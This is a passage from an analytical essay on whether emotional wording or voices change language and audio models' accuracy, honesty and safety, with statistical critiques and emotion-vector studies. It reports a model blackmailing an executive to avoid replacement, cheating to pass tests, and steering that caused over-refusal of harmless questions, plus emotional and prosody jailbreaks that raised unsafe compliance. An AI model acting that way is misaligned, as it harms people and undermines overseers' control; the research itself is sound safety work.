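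Shi and colleagues go too far in saying that warmth is not the root cause, because another of their experiments suggests that warmth can reduce honesty. In that experiment, they trained the same three models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions. Scores on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points after warm training. Scores were higher in all three models when the tone varied to suit the task. MASK has only 125 items, so the two smaller drops are uncertain.

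The same experiment found no increase in sycophancy after warm training, but there was little room for one because the Llama model gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before any training.

### The same emotional sentences on ten tasks

The reply also includes the closest thing to a test of whether emotional effects carry over from one task to another. Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks, which made 13,312 emotional versions. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, that emotion caused in the two models that had no further training.

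| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | +11 | −6 |
| Logic | 0 | −2 |
| Writing code | −2 | −3 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0 | +2 |
| Honesty under pressure | +11 | +9 |
| Resisting sycophancy | +2 | +1 |
| Trivia | −4 | −4 |
| Safe replies to harmful or sensitive prompts | −1 | +5 |
| Medical exam questions | +4 | −3 |
| Medical reasoning | −14 | −6 |

Emotion made both models less accurate in medical reasoning but more honest. The Llama model sometimes referred emotional users to crisis support instead of answering their medical question, much as Qwen3-8B had offered sympathy in place of an answer. Which model was more sensitive depended on the task, with emotion having a larger effect on Llama in maths and medical reasoning but on DeepSeek in safety.

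Happy sentences generally affected accuracy least, but they produced the lowest or joint lowest rate of safe replies in all six model versions that the team tested, including those with further training. A tester who used accuracy to choose which emotions to include in a safety test would have left out happiness.

Two base models are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation between tasks. EMOFACT also compares emotional questions with bare ones, so adding unemotional sentences might have changed the scores just as much.

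*Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety*, an undated forum post, shows why that control is necessary. It describes a test of nine short framings, some emotional (such as guilt or a threat) and some not, on three accuracy benchmarks and 440 unsafe requests. In the two OpenAI models, every framing reduced compliance with unsafe requests, by 28% to 41% relative to the bare request. One unemotional framing reduced it by 30%. That framing was also the only one that significantly raised average compliance across all six models, because the Llama and Qwen models complied more when it was used. The framings changed the OpenAI models' accuracy by no more than 5%, but the accuracy tests ran only once and have wide margins of error.

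The full set of framings suggests that almost any added sentence makes OpenAI's models more cautious. A tester who used only the emotional framings would have reported that guilt and threats have this effect, without learning that other sentences do too.

### Testing for a single factor

A latent-factor model could test directly whether one property lies behind the shifts on different tasks. In the simplest version,

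x = λF + e

where x is how much emotion changes a given model's score on a given task, F is that model's general sensitivity to emotion, λ (the loading) is how strongly the task reflects that sensitivity, and e is everything else. Each model has one F, and each task has one λ.

The idea can be tested because it limits how the tasks can correlate. If the shifts are in standard units and a single factor explains all the correlations between them, the correlation between any two tasks is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for refusals, 0.7 for facts, 0.6 for medical reasoning and 0.5 for agreement with users. Refusals and facts should then correlate at 0.56, and medical reasoning and agreement with users at 0.30. Four tasks have six correlations but only four loadings, so some sets of correlations can't come from a single factor. For example, a single factor could not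 explain the results if refusals correlated only with facts, and medical reasoning only with agreement with users, because all four loadings would have to be nonzero and refusals would then also correlate with medical reasoning.

Even a good fit would not show that the factor reflected sensitivity to emotion. Researchers would also need to measure shifts after unemotional wording changes and include a second factor for general sensitivity to wording. If that second factor alone explained the correlations, the models would differ in how they respond to added text, emotional or not.

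Model size is another rival explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted factor models to scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. He proposed a statistical model that accounts for size before estimating capabilities. Sensitivity to wording may also depend partly on size. In the forum post's safety test, the smaller models shifted more than the larger ones under eight of the nine framings. The largest model Huang and colleagues tested was also the steadiest, although models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

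Kearns studied capabilities, not emotion. The studies of emotional prompts by Joshi, Zhao, Patel, Huang, Shi and their colleagues cover between one and nine models each, and none reports a factor test of this kind. Joshi and colleagues' statistical model lets overall accuracy vary between AI models but, as they describe it, doesn't estimate how much the effect of emotion varies. Nine models are also too few for such a test. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two tasks would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 100, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

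Small effects also make it hard to detect whether sensitivity carries over. Suppose models' true shifts in accuracy have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and adding emotion changes whether a model answers correctly on 5% of questions. With 500 questions, the standard error of each model's measured shift would be about one point, so true differences between models would account for only a fifth of the variance in measured shifts. The measured shifts on two such tasks would correlate at only about 0.2, even if each model's true shift were the same on both. For true differences to account for four fifths of the variance, testers would need about 8,000 questions per task.

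A smaller study could still be useful if it used stronger material. Researchers could take the stories from *FreakOut-LLM*, which have already raised compliance with harmful requests, and place them before prompts that ask factual questions or state a user's mistaken opinion. The neutral texts and unemotional reports of the same dangers would serve as controls. If the models whose compliance rose most after the distressing stories also changed most on the other two tasks, and the unemotional reports produced no such pattern, that would be evidence of a general sensitivity to emotion.

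## Do different emotions expose different weaknesses?

Even if a model's reaction to emotion doesn't carry over from one task to another, it could still differ between emotions on a single task. Affective suites publish a separate score for each emotion, which assumes that it does. The speech test by Feng and colleagues is a good check on this assumption because each of its 520 requests has the same words and speaker in every condition, so wording can't explain a difference between emotions.

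### What the speech test found

Feng and colleagues also required listeners to agree on the emotion in each recording. These listeners first had to label at least 95% of a set of practice clips correctly. The practice clips, and the performances that the speech synthesiser imitated, came from CREMA-D, a collection of short clips by 91 actors. According to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, listeners recognised the intended emotion in CREMA-D's audio only 40.9% of the time. The test recordings are therefore probably clearer than most emotional speech, and models might react differently to ambiguous voices.

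The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge model marked as unsafe. Each neutral figure comes from 520 recordings and each emotion's figure from 1,560, because each emotion came in three strengths.

| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.54 | 1.15 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
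| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.23 | 22.31 | 28.08 | 21.73 | 32.18 | 30.19 |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.88 | 70.77 | 81.03 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 72.56 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.04 | 71.79 | 67.76 | 67.50 | 68.85 | 69.29 |
| SpeechGPT | 17.50 | 12.82 | 14.87 | 14.36 | 14.48 | 16.35 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.27 | 8.01 | 5.58 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 3.14 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 1.73 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.63 | 3.14 | 1.99 |
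| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.81 | 2.89 | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| **Average** | 19.9 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

Feng and colleagues concluded that each model has its own "blind spot" and that no single emotion is the most dangerous for every model. They also concluded that medium-strength emotion often poses the greatest risk.

On average, emotional voices were no riskier than the neutral one. The averages range from 18.9% for fear to 20.8% for disgust, with neutral at 19.9%. They mostly reflect the three least safe models (both SALMONNs and Typhoon-audio), which account for 86% of the neutral total. Disgust is highest because of SALMONN 13B. Without that model, happiness would be highest, at 14.5%, and disgust would fall to 14.1%, about the same as neutral.

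Effects in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. Compared with a neutral voice, an angry one lowered SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate by 11.9 percentage points, but raised Typhoon-audio's by 7.8 and MiniCPM's by 4.7. The effect of emotion here depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. If the interaction is real, neither "anger weakens refusals" nor "anger strengthens refusals" is true of all models.

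In SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT, the neutral voice had the highest unsafe rate of the six voices, so their "blind spot" was neutral speech rather than any emotion.

### How chance picks a worst emotion

The worst emotion varies from model to model about as much as it would by chance, so this variation is not evidence that emotion matters. Any list of six percentages has a highest one, even if the true rates are identical. If emotion made no difference and each condition were equally likely to come out highest, we would expect about five different worst conditions across ten models. The table has five, or six if Gemini-1.5-flash's tie is broken in favour of happiness.

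How much a percentage varies by chance depends on its standard error:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

If the true rate is 3%, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points with 520 recordings and 0.43 with 1,560. The difference between a neutral and an emotional voice has a standard error of about 0.86 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of a point or more. If five emotional voices all had a true rate of 3%, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about one point on average, compared with the 1.15 points observed for Gemini-1.5-flash.

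Some of the counts are tiny. Qwen2.5-Omni did worst on sadness, with six unsafe replies to 1,560 sad recordings. It gave four each to disgust, fear and happiness, and two to anger.

Testers also make many comparisons. Comparing six conditions in pairs takes 15 tests per model, or 150 for ten models. If emotion had no effect, a 5% significance threshold would still flag seven or eight of them on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, which form only six pairs, and found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%.

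Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions, which gives 15 pairs, the same number as six emotion conditions would. Five pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. The recommended procedure is to test first for any differences, and to compare individual pairs only if there are some.

The published speech results allow a rough version of this correction. Comparing each emotional voice with the neutral one gives 50 tests across the ten models. A simple test that treats every recording as independent finds ten differences at the 5% level, compared with two or three expected by chance. The Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests is 0.1%, and four differences clearly meet it:

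- anger and fear in SALMONN 7B, both of which made the model *safer*;
- disgust in SALMONN 13B;
- anger in MiniCPM.

The result for anger in Typhoon-audio is borderline. So the way a request is spoken affects some models, and anger appears to have opposite effects in different models. But the results don't support naming a worst emotion for each of the ten models.

Here too, the result depends on the scoring method. Phrase matching and the judge model give the same single worst voice for only three models: SpeechGPT, MiniCPM and Gemini-2.0-flash.

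### The same requests in every condition

The simple test above ignores the best feature of the design, which is that it repeats the same requests in different voices. Some requests are much more likely than others to get an unsafe reply in any voice, and comparing each request with itself across voices removes those differences. The published totals don't allow this comparison because they don't show which requests got unsafe replies.

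Knowing which requests succeeded in both voices could change the conclusion, but that information is missing. At medium strength, Gemini-2.0-flash gave 32 unsafe replies to disgusted voices and 16 to neutral ones, on the same 520 requests. If all 16 requests that succeeded in the neutral voice also succeeded in the disgusted one, the disgusted voice changed the outcome for 16 requests, always for the worse. Chance would produce a split that uneven about three times in 100,000. If no request succeeded in both voices, the disgusted voice changed 48 outcomes, 32 for the worse and 16 for the better, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The significance threshold after correcting for 15 comparisons is 0.33%, so the difference would be significant if the overlap were complete but not if there were none.

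Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the difference between each pair of models compared, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Reporting the same figures for each pair of emotions would settle the Gemini case.

Repeated requests can also make results look more precise than they are, because three angry recordings of one request, at low, medium and high strength, are not three independent pieces of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

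### Is medium strength the riskiest?

Feng and colleagues examined the effect of emotional strength only for the emotional voice with the highest unsafe rate in each model. They report that "most" models were least safe at medium strength, which by their figures means five out of ten. Two were least safe at low strength, two at high strength, and Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at all three.

If strength made no difference, medium would still come out highest in at least five of the nine models without a tie about 14% of the time, and any one of the levels would do so about 43% of the time. Medium's lead was also small in several cases. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, there were seven unsafe replies at medium strength and six at low strength.

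Averaging the same figures gives the opposite result. Medium strength has the lowest average unsafe rate, at 21.2%, compared with 22.3% for low and 23.0% for high. Most of that reversal comes from SALMONN 13B, whose unsafe rate for disgust was 88.1% at low strength, 72.3% at medium and 82.7% at high. Neither summary supports a general rule about strength.

Emotion of medium strength could plausibly have the most effect. In *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*, Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021) asked people to identify the emotion in wordless sounds such as screams and laughter. Accuracy rose from 49% for low-strength sounds to 58% for strong ones, then fell to 43% for the most extreme, while ratings of arousal rose at every step. A model that responds to a recognisable emotion might therefore react most to moderate or strong expressions, while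 one that responds to arousal should react most to extreme ones. The speech test can't distinguish these possibilities well, because its checkers agreed on the emotion in every recording, including the strongest.

The strength of the emotion has by far the clearest effect on MiniCPM. Its unsafe rate for anger was 3.5% at low strength, 3.7% at medium and 16.9% at high. The two lower figures are close to the neutral rate of 3.3%, so almost all of the increase for anger comes from the 520 recordings of intense anger.

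That jump is far too large to be due to chance, but arousal alone is a poor explanation for it. *The perception of caricatured emotion in voice* reports that exaggerating a vocal expression raised listeners' ratings of arousal for all four emotions tested. If arousal were enough, intense fear and intense happiness should also have affected MiniCPM strongly. The model gave 88 unsafe replies to intense anger, more than it gave to any other emotion across all three strengths combined. The totals for fear and happiness were 72 and 73.

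The difference might come from something specific to anger, such as a tone of authority, or from something specific to the recordings. Feng and colleagues sampled an actor's clip for each emotion and strength, but they don't make clear whether they used a new clip for every request. If all 520 recordings of intense anger imitate one performance, we can't tell whether MiniCPM responded to intense anger or to something else about that performance.

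### Anger or an unusual voice?

Keeping the words the same removes many confounds, but a voice can't become angry without changing in pitch, loudness or pace. The disgusted recordings in the speech test, for example, averaged 8.35 seconds, while the other voices averaged between 6.98 and 7.41.

A second speech experiment suggests that such differences may matter as much as the emotion. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) played harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio in several styles, with the same synthetic voice and wording. Of 95 requests, four succeeded in a neutral style, 35 in an angry style and 32 in a style that was simply fast. Whispering, which is not an agitated style, succeeded with 28.

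The gap of three requests between angry and fast speech could easily be due to chance, no matter which requests succeeded in each style, so anger may have added nothing to the effect of an unusual delivery. Qian and Li suggest that safety training may contain too little emotionally intense speech, but they also say the model may be responding to a speaker in crisis.

Their result for anger also contradicts the earlier one. In the test by Feng and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio gave the fewest unsafe replies, 1.15%, when the voice was angry. The two teams used different speech synthesisers, requests and judges, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Knowing that a recording was "angry" was therefore not enough to predict whether it would make this model more or less safe.

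### One dataset, three headlines

Feng and colleagues grouped their results by emotion category. They could equally have grouped them by valence (happiness versus the four unpleasant emotions) or arousal (agitated versus calm voices). The table shows both alternatives for three models, using the unsafe rates already given.

| Grouping | MiniCPM | Gemini-2.0-flash | SALMONN 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst category | Anger, 8.0% | Disgust, 4.8% | Neutral, 34.2% |
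| Unpleasant against pleasant | 5.3% against 4.7% | 3.3% against 4.0% | 25.6% against 32.2% |
| Agitated against calm, with disgust as agitated | 5.7% against 3.1% | 3.6% against 2.8% | 26.1% against 30.2% |
| Agitated against calm, with disgust as calm | 5.8% against 4.4% | 3.2% against 3.8% | 25.4% against 29.1% |

For MiniCPM, the three summaries would be "vulnerable to anger", "slightly more vulnerable to unpleasant emotion" and "vulnerable to agitated voices". They are compatible, but a developer who believed the last one would also test excited, happy users, whose voices had much less effect than angry ones.

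Gemini-2.0-flash's least safe results came from one unpleasant emotion, but on average it was less safe with pleasant voices than with unpleasant ones. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, which readers couldn't tell from a report that showed only the grouped percentages. Whether agitated or calm voices look worse depends on which group includes disgust.

SALMONN 7B could appear to be a model that any emotion makes safer, one that is more vulnerable to pleasant voices, or one that is more vulnerable to calm voices. The differences here are too large to dismiss as chance, so more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

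Disgust is also hard to classify. *The implicit processing of categorical and dimensional strategies*, a brain-imaging study of faces, treats it as unpleasant and high-arousal. The evidence from voices is less clear. High arousal usually goes with high pitch, according to *The role of the age and gender*. But *Valence, arousal, and task effects in emotional prosody processing* (Paulmann, Bleichner and Kotz, 2013) reports an average pitch of 196 hertz for disgust in recordings by two German actors, much closer to sadness (185) than to anger (264). Fear also averaged 196 hertz, although most lists class it as a high-arousal emotion.

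The groups are also badly unbalanced. The pleasant group contains only happy voices and, if disgust counts as agitated, the calm group contains only sad ones. No voice in the safety test is both pleasant and calm. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* (Liang, van Hout and van Heuven, 2026) used a more balanced set, with two emotions for each combination of valence and arousal. Its pleasant, calm emotions were tenderness and relief.

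### A fairer comparison of taxonomies

Regrouping the averages can't show which taxonomy describes a model best, because each recording gets its valence and arousal from its emotion label, so mild anger and furious shouting count as equally agitated. A fairer test would have people rate every recording for valence and arousal, then compare how well the labels and the ratings predict the model's replies.

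One way to do this is with competing regressions. For a single AI model, each would have the form

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + E + uᵣ + vₛ

where p is the probability of an unsafe reply to request r in performance s. The logarithm keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. The terms uᵣ and vₛ are random effects. They allow some requests to succeed more easily than others, and some performances to be more effective, for reasons unrelated to the taxonomy. E is the contribution of emotion, and only this term differs between the regressions:

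- **Categories:** E is a separate number for each label.
- **Valence and arousal:** E = b₁V + b₂A, where V and A are listeners' ratings of the recording.
- **Appraisals:** E also includes ratings of evaluations such as how urgent the situation seems and how much power the speaker has over it.

Listeners can supply such ratings. *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures* (Nordström, Laukka and colleagues, 2017) asked Australians and Indians to listen to actors' voices and judge the situation each speaker was responding to, including how urgent and pleasant it was and how much power the speaker had. The pattern of judgments for each emotion was generally consistent across cultures.

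When there are more than two conditions, a random effect for each request serves the same purpose as a paired comparison. The effect has to apply to individual requests because broader groups don't capture enough of the variation between them. When Mandujano Reyes grouped exam questions only by subject, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130.

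The recordings also need to vary within each emotion. If all recordings of the same emotion had identical valence and arousal ratings, the regression on those ratings would be a restricted version of the regression on categories and could never fit the original data better. Paulmann and colleagues had listeners rate the speaker's arousal in each sentence, then selected the most and least aroused sentences for every emotion. A safety test built this way would include both calm and agitated anger.

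Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 9% of agitated recordings and 3% of calm ones, and these rates are the same for anger and fear. If 80% of the angry recordings are agitated but only 20% of the fearful ones are, the overall unsafe-reply rate will be 7.8% for anger and 4.2% for fear. A tester would conclude that the model is more vulnerable to anger, even though only agitation affected its replies.

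Testers should judge the regressions by how well they predict replies to new requests and to performances by new actors. Separate numbers for five or more emotions can fit the quirks of the original recordings more closely than two slopes can, but that advantage disappears on new recordings if it came only from the quirks. Leaving out random recordings would not be enough, because the data used to fit the regression would still include other recordings of the same performances.

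The comparison also needs two simpler regressions, one with no emotion term and one that uses only pitch, loudness and pace. The possible results would then mean the following.

| Result on new recordings | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Labels predict best, and calm and agitated anger have similar effects | Emotion categories |
| Valence and arousal predict at least as well as labels, and adding labels doesn't help | Two dimensions |
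| Ratings of power or urgency improve on valence and arousal, for example by separating anger from equally agitated fear | Appraisals |
| The effect of an emotion changes with the situation, in ways the testers predicted in advance | Constructed emotion |
| Pitch, loudness and pace predict as well as any emotion term | An effect of delivery, with no need for a taxonomy |
| Nothing beats the regression without emotion | No detectable effect of emotion |

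The result could well be mixed. Liang and colleagues ran similar regressions on Dutch and Korean listeners' ratings of how intense emotional voices sounded. Arousal, valence and membership of the basic emotions all predicted the ratings, but some emotions did not fit each pattern. Arousal may be a good predictor for speech, since *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* argues that the features of sound that convey emotion in both voices and music are more clearly related to arousal than to particular emotions. But people still hear those sounds as "anger" or "fear", and a model trained on human descriptions of speech might learn to do the same.

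The answer could also differ between AI models, so testers would need to fit the regressions to each model separately or include terms that let the effect of emotion vary by model. Feng and colleagues have published their recordings, so another team could collect the ratings without making new speech. But if each combination of emotion and strength is based on a single actor's clip, the recordings contain only 16 distinct performances, including the neutral one. This is too few to separate several appraisals from one another, no matter how many requests each voice reads.

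## Do language models represent emotion as categories or as dimensions?

The regressions proposed for the speech test would compare emotion taxonomies by how well they predict a model's replies. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If these numbers separated fear from anger as clearly as fear from joy, that would favour categories. If the numbers for fear and anger were similar because both emotions are unpleasant and agitated, two dimensions might be enough.

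### How to extract an emotion vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find an emotion vector, researchers average the activations over many texts about one emotion and subtract a baseline average:

v(fear) = average activations on fearful text − average activations on baseline text

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token. If fearful texts averaged (5, 2) and baseline texts (3, 3), the fear vector would be (2, −1). Researchers can measure how strongly the activations on a new text point in that direction. They can also steer the model, commonly by adding the vector to its activations while it writes a reply. Steering is the stronger test of whether the model uses the direction, because a direction could match fearful text without influencing anything the model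 writes.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine can depend heavily on the baseline that researchers subtract to get each vector. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes a study of "pain" vectors in which the cosine between pain and fear was 0.12 when the baseline included sentences about fear, but 0.58 when it was neutral text. Whether two feelings look like separate categories can therefore depend on the choice of baseline.

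### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion vectors is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in April. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt the emotion but the text didn't name it. To compute each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main patterns that appeared in unemotional conversations.

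The first two principal components of the 171 vectors, the directions along which the vectors differ most, accounted for 26% and 15% of the variance. In an earlier study, people had rated 45 of the same emotions for valence and arousal. For those 45, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66, which roughly reproduces Russell's circle.

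The two components also leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, but much of it could reflect distinctions that valence and arousal miss.

Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the vectors into ten groups that make intuitive sense. One contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and another anger, hostility and frustration. But researchers choose how many groups the sorting method produces, and the team tried several numbers, so ten sensible groups are not evidence of ten natural categories. Groups with few emotions between them would be better evidence.

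Other studies seem to favour categories or dimensions more clearly, but their methods partly determine the result. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Qwen and Llama models to predict the emotion labels of about 400,000 short texts. A language model had labelled each text as neutral or as one of Ekman's six emotions. Accuracy rose from 72% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 81% in one with 8 billion, and the emotions formed tighter clusters in the larger models. However, the plots of these clusters show the output of classifiers trained to separate the seven labels, so some clustering was inevitable.

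The more informative result is that anger and disgust overlapped almost completely in all four models plotted. A test suite that scores anger and disgust separately might be testing nearly the same thing twice in these models, although the overlap may have arisen because the labelling model confused the two.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 organised English and Chinese emotion words by valence and arousal. The researchers used emotion labels to guide the mapping, so some of that organisation comes from the labels. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of nonlinear structure that fits psychological models. If emotions lie along a curve, adding enough of a straight vector could push a model into a state that no ordinary text produces.

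### Meaning or vocabulary?

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find their geometry surprising, and they expected that simple word embeddings might show similar structure. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and the list is the same in every sentence.

Barenholtz tested whether embeddings can identify the emotion in a story that never names it, using 709 stories about 12 emotions. Another team had generated the stories using the same instructions but a different model. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' embeddings, which ignores word order. This method picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for guessing. With only the embedding of the emotion word and no training stories, it picked the right emotion for 28% to 33%.

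Banning the word "desperate" from a story therefore doesn't remove other words associated with desperation. Anthropic's example is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. The result shows that reading an emotion from activations is weak evidence that a model represents more than associations between words. It doesn't show that Claude does no better than word averages, because Claude never processed these stories.

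Arousal may be more informative than valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites earlier research that found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of word embeddings. We would therefore expect to find valence in a language model from vocabulary alone, but a leading arousal component is harder to explain that way.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers wrote messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken. In Claude's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was dangerous, which word averages can't explain. Testers could use this design for a fear condition because changing one number keeps length, style and vocabulary almost constant. However, it changes the danger along with the fear.

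### The user's emotion and the reply's

Affective red-team tests mostly concern the user's emotion, so it matters whether a model represents that emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who planned to drive all night without sleep. Activity just before the reply began predicted the reply's emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

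In a larger set of dialogues, the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. It made little difference which speaker was the AI. The vectors also tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood, and a search for a lasting mood found no convincing evidence of one.

A frightened user and a frightened reply therefore correspond to different directions in Claude. The vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker, so adding the "afraid" vector while Claude writes is closer to scripting a frightened assistant than to having a calm assistant reply to a frightened user. Affective susceptibility refers only to the second case.

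### What steering changed in Claude

Anthropic's steering experiments show that the vectors influence behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to the text of some activities made Claude choose them more often, and adding "hostile" made it choose them less often. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted Claude's preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

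Emotion vectors also affected serious misbehaviour. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when a modest amount of the "desperate" vector was added and fell to zero with the same amount of "calm". In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the same two vectors changed how often Claude cheated to pass the tests.

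Valence and arousal don't predict the blackmail results well. Steering towards either happiness or sadness lowered the blackmail rate, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the results. Steering against calm raised the rate, but so did steering against nervousness, although the two are near opposites in both valence and arousal. In the transcripts, Claude's reasoning became panicked when it was steered against calm, and confident with few moral doubts when it was steered against nervousness, which may be why both raised the rate. An appraisal theorist could explain both increases, since Claude would overestimate the threat in the first case and underestimate the risk of acting in the second.

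These experiments did not test compliance with users' harmful requests.

### Arousal, refusal and agreement

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) did measure refusal. Sun, Yan and colleagues extracted vectors for 27 emotions from a public collection of labelled texts, with neutral texts as the baseline, in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then searched for the directions that best matched its ratings. In Llama, the emotion vectors' positions along the two directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

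With only 27 emotions and several components to combine, a close fit is fairly easy to get. A better check used human ratings of 44,728 English words. The valence direction correlated with the ratings at up to 0.71, but the arousal direction reached no more than 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to single words lacking the context that conveys arousal. Steering did support the arousal label. Pushing Llama along that direction made its writing more agitated, as scored by a separate program, but not much more pleasant or unpleasant.

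Steering Llama toward higher arousal generally made it refuse less and agree more with users' stated opinions, and steering it toward lower arousal did the reverse. On one set of political questions, agreement fell from 78% to 61% with lower arousal and rose to 84% with higher arousal. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Valence also changed both behaviours, but not always in the same direction. Refusal followed the same pattern in the Qwen models, but only with much stronger steering.

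Refusals of harmless questions rose and fell with refusals of harmful ones. With the strongest steering against arousal, Llama's refusals on one harmless set rose from 20% to 86%. Much of this looks like a change in how readily the model refuses, rather than in how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures at that strength are unreliable because 29% to 71% of the output was abnormal. At moderate strengths, less than 2% of the output was abnormal, and the effects were smaller but still clear. The study counted refusals but did not count useful harmful answers, so fewer refusals need not mean that the model gave more dangerous help.

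Sun and colleagues argue that arousal has more consistent effects across the two behaviours than single-emotion vectors do. Their evidence is mixed. They report that disgust, the strongest single emotion, reduced political agreement by 11 points, compared with 17 for arousal, but their table lists a drop of 21 points for another single emotion.

A bigger difficulty is that adding any of six emotion vectors (anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness) made Llama refuse more harmful requests. At the lowest strength in the table, refusals rose from 86.5% to between 90.5% and 93.5%. Llama had rated excitement as highly pleasant and more activated than any other emotion, so if arousal lowers refusal, adding excitement should have reduced refusals. The baseline may explain this, because all six vectors include whatever separates emotional text from neutral text. The researchers removed this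 shared part before they fitted the arousal direction. If the shared part raises refusal, it could outweigh the effect of arousal in the excitement vector.

Either way, the results give little support to ranking emotions. All six emotions changed refusal in the same direction, and their effects differed by only two to six points at each strength. Llama also rated fear and anger almost the same on valence and arousal, so those two dimensions can't separate them. Sun and colleagues suggest adding dominance as a third.

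### Judgement or choice of words?

Sun and colleagues propose "lexical mediation" to explain why a direction derived from emotion words affects refusal. Refusals depend on a few typical words. In Llama, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant replies, which more often began with words such as "Here". Refusal words lay on the unpleasant, calm side of the map of valence and arousal. Raising arousal therefore makes these words less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from how it starts.

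An experiment suggests that these words matter. Interfering with the model's scores for 21 typical words while it wrote sharply changed the refusal rate, whereas interfering with 21 random words had no effect.

On this account, emotional text might make a model less likely to start its reply with "I can't" even though the model judges the request to be just as harmful as before. Affective red-team scores may therefore not show that emotion clouds the model's judgement, which is a natural way to read them. A developer would still have a safety problem, and the change would still count as affective susceptibility, which is defined by behaviour. But training the model to recognise harm in emotional messages would not fix it. Testers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to label each request as harmful or harmless with the same emotional text in place. If the labels stayed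 the same while refusals changed, the problem would be in how the model turns its judgement into a reply.

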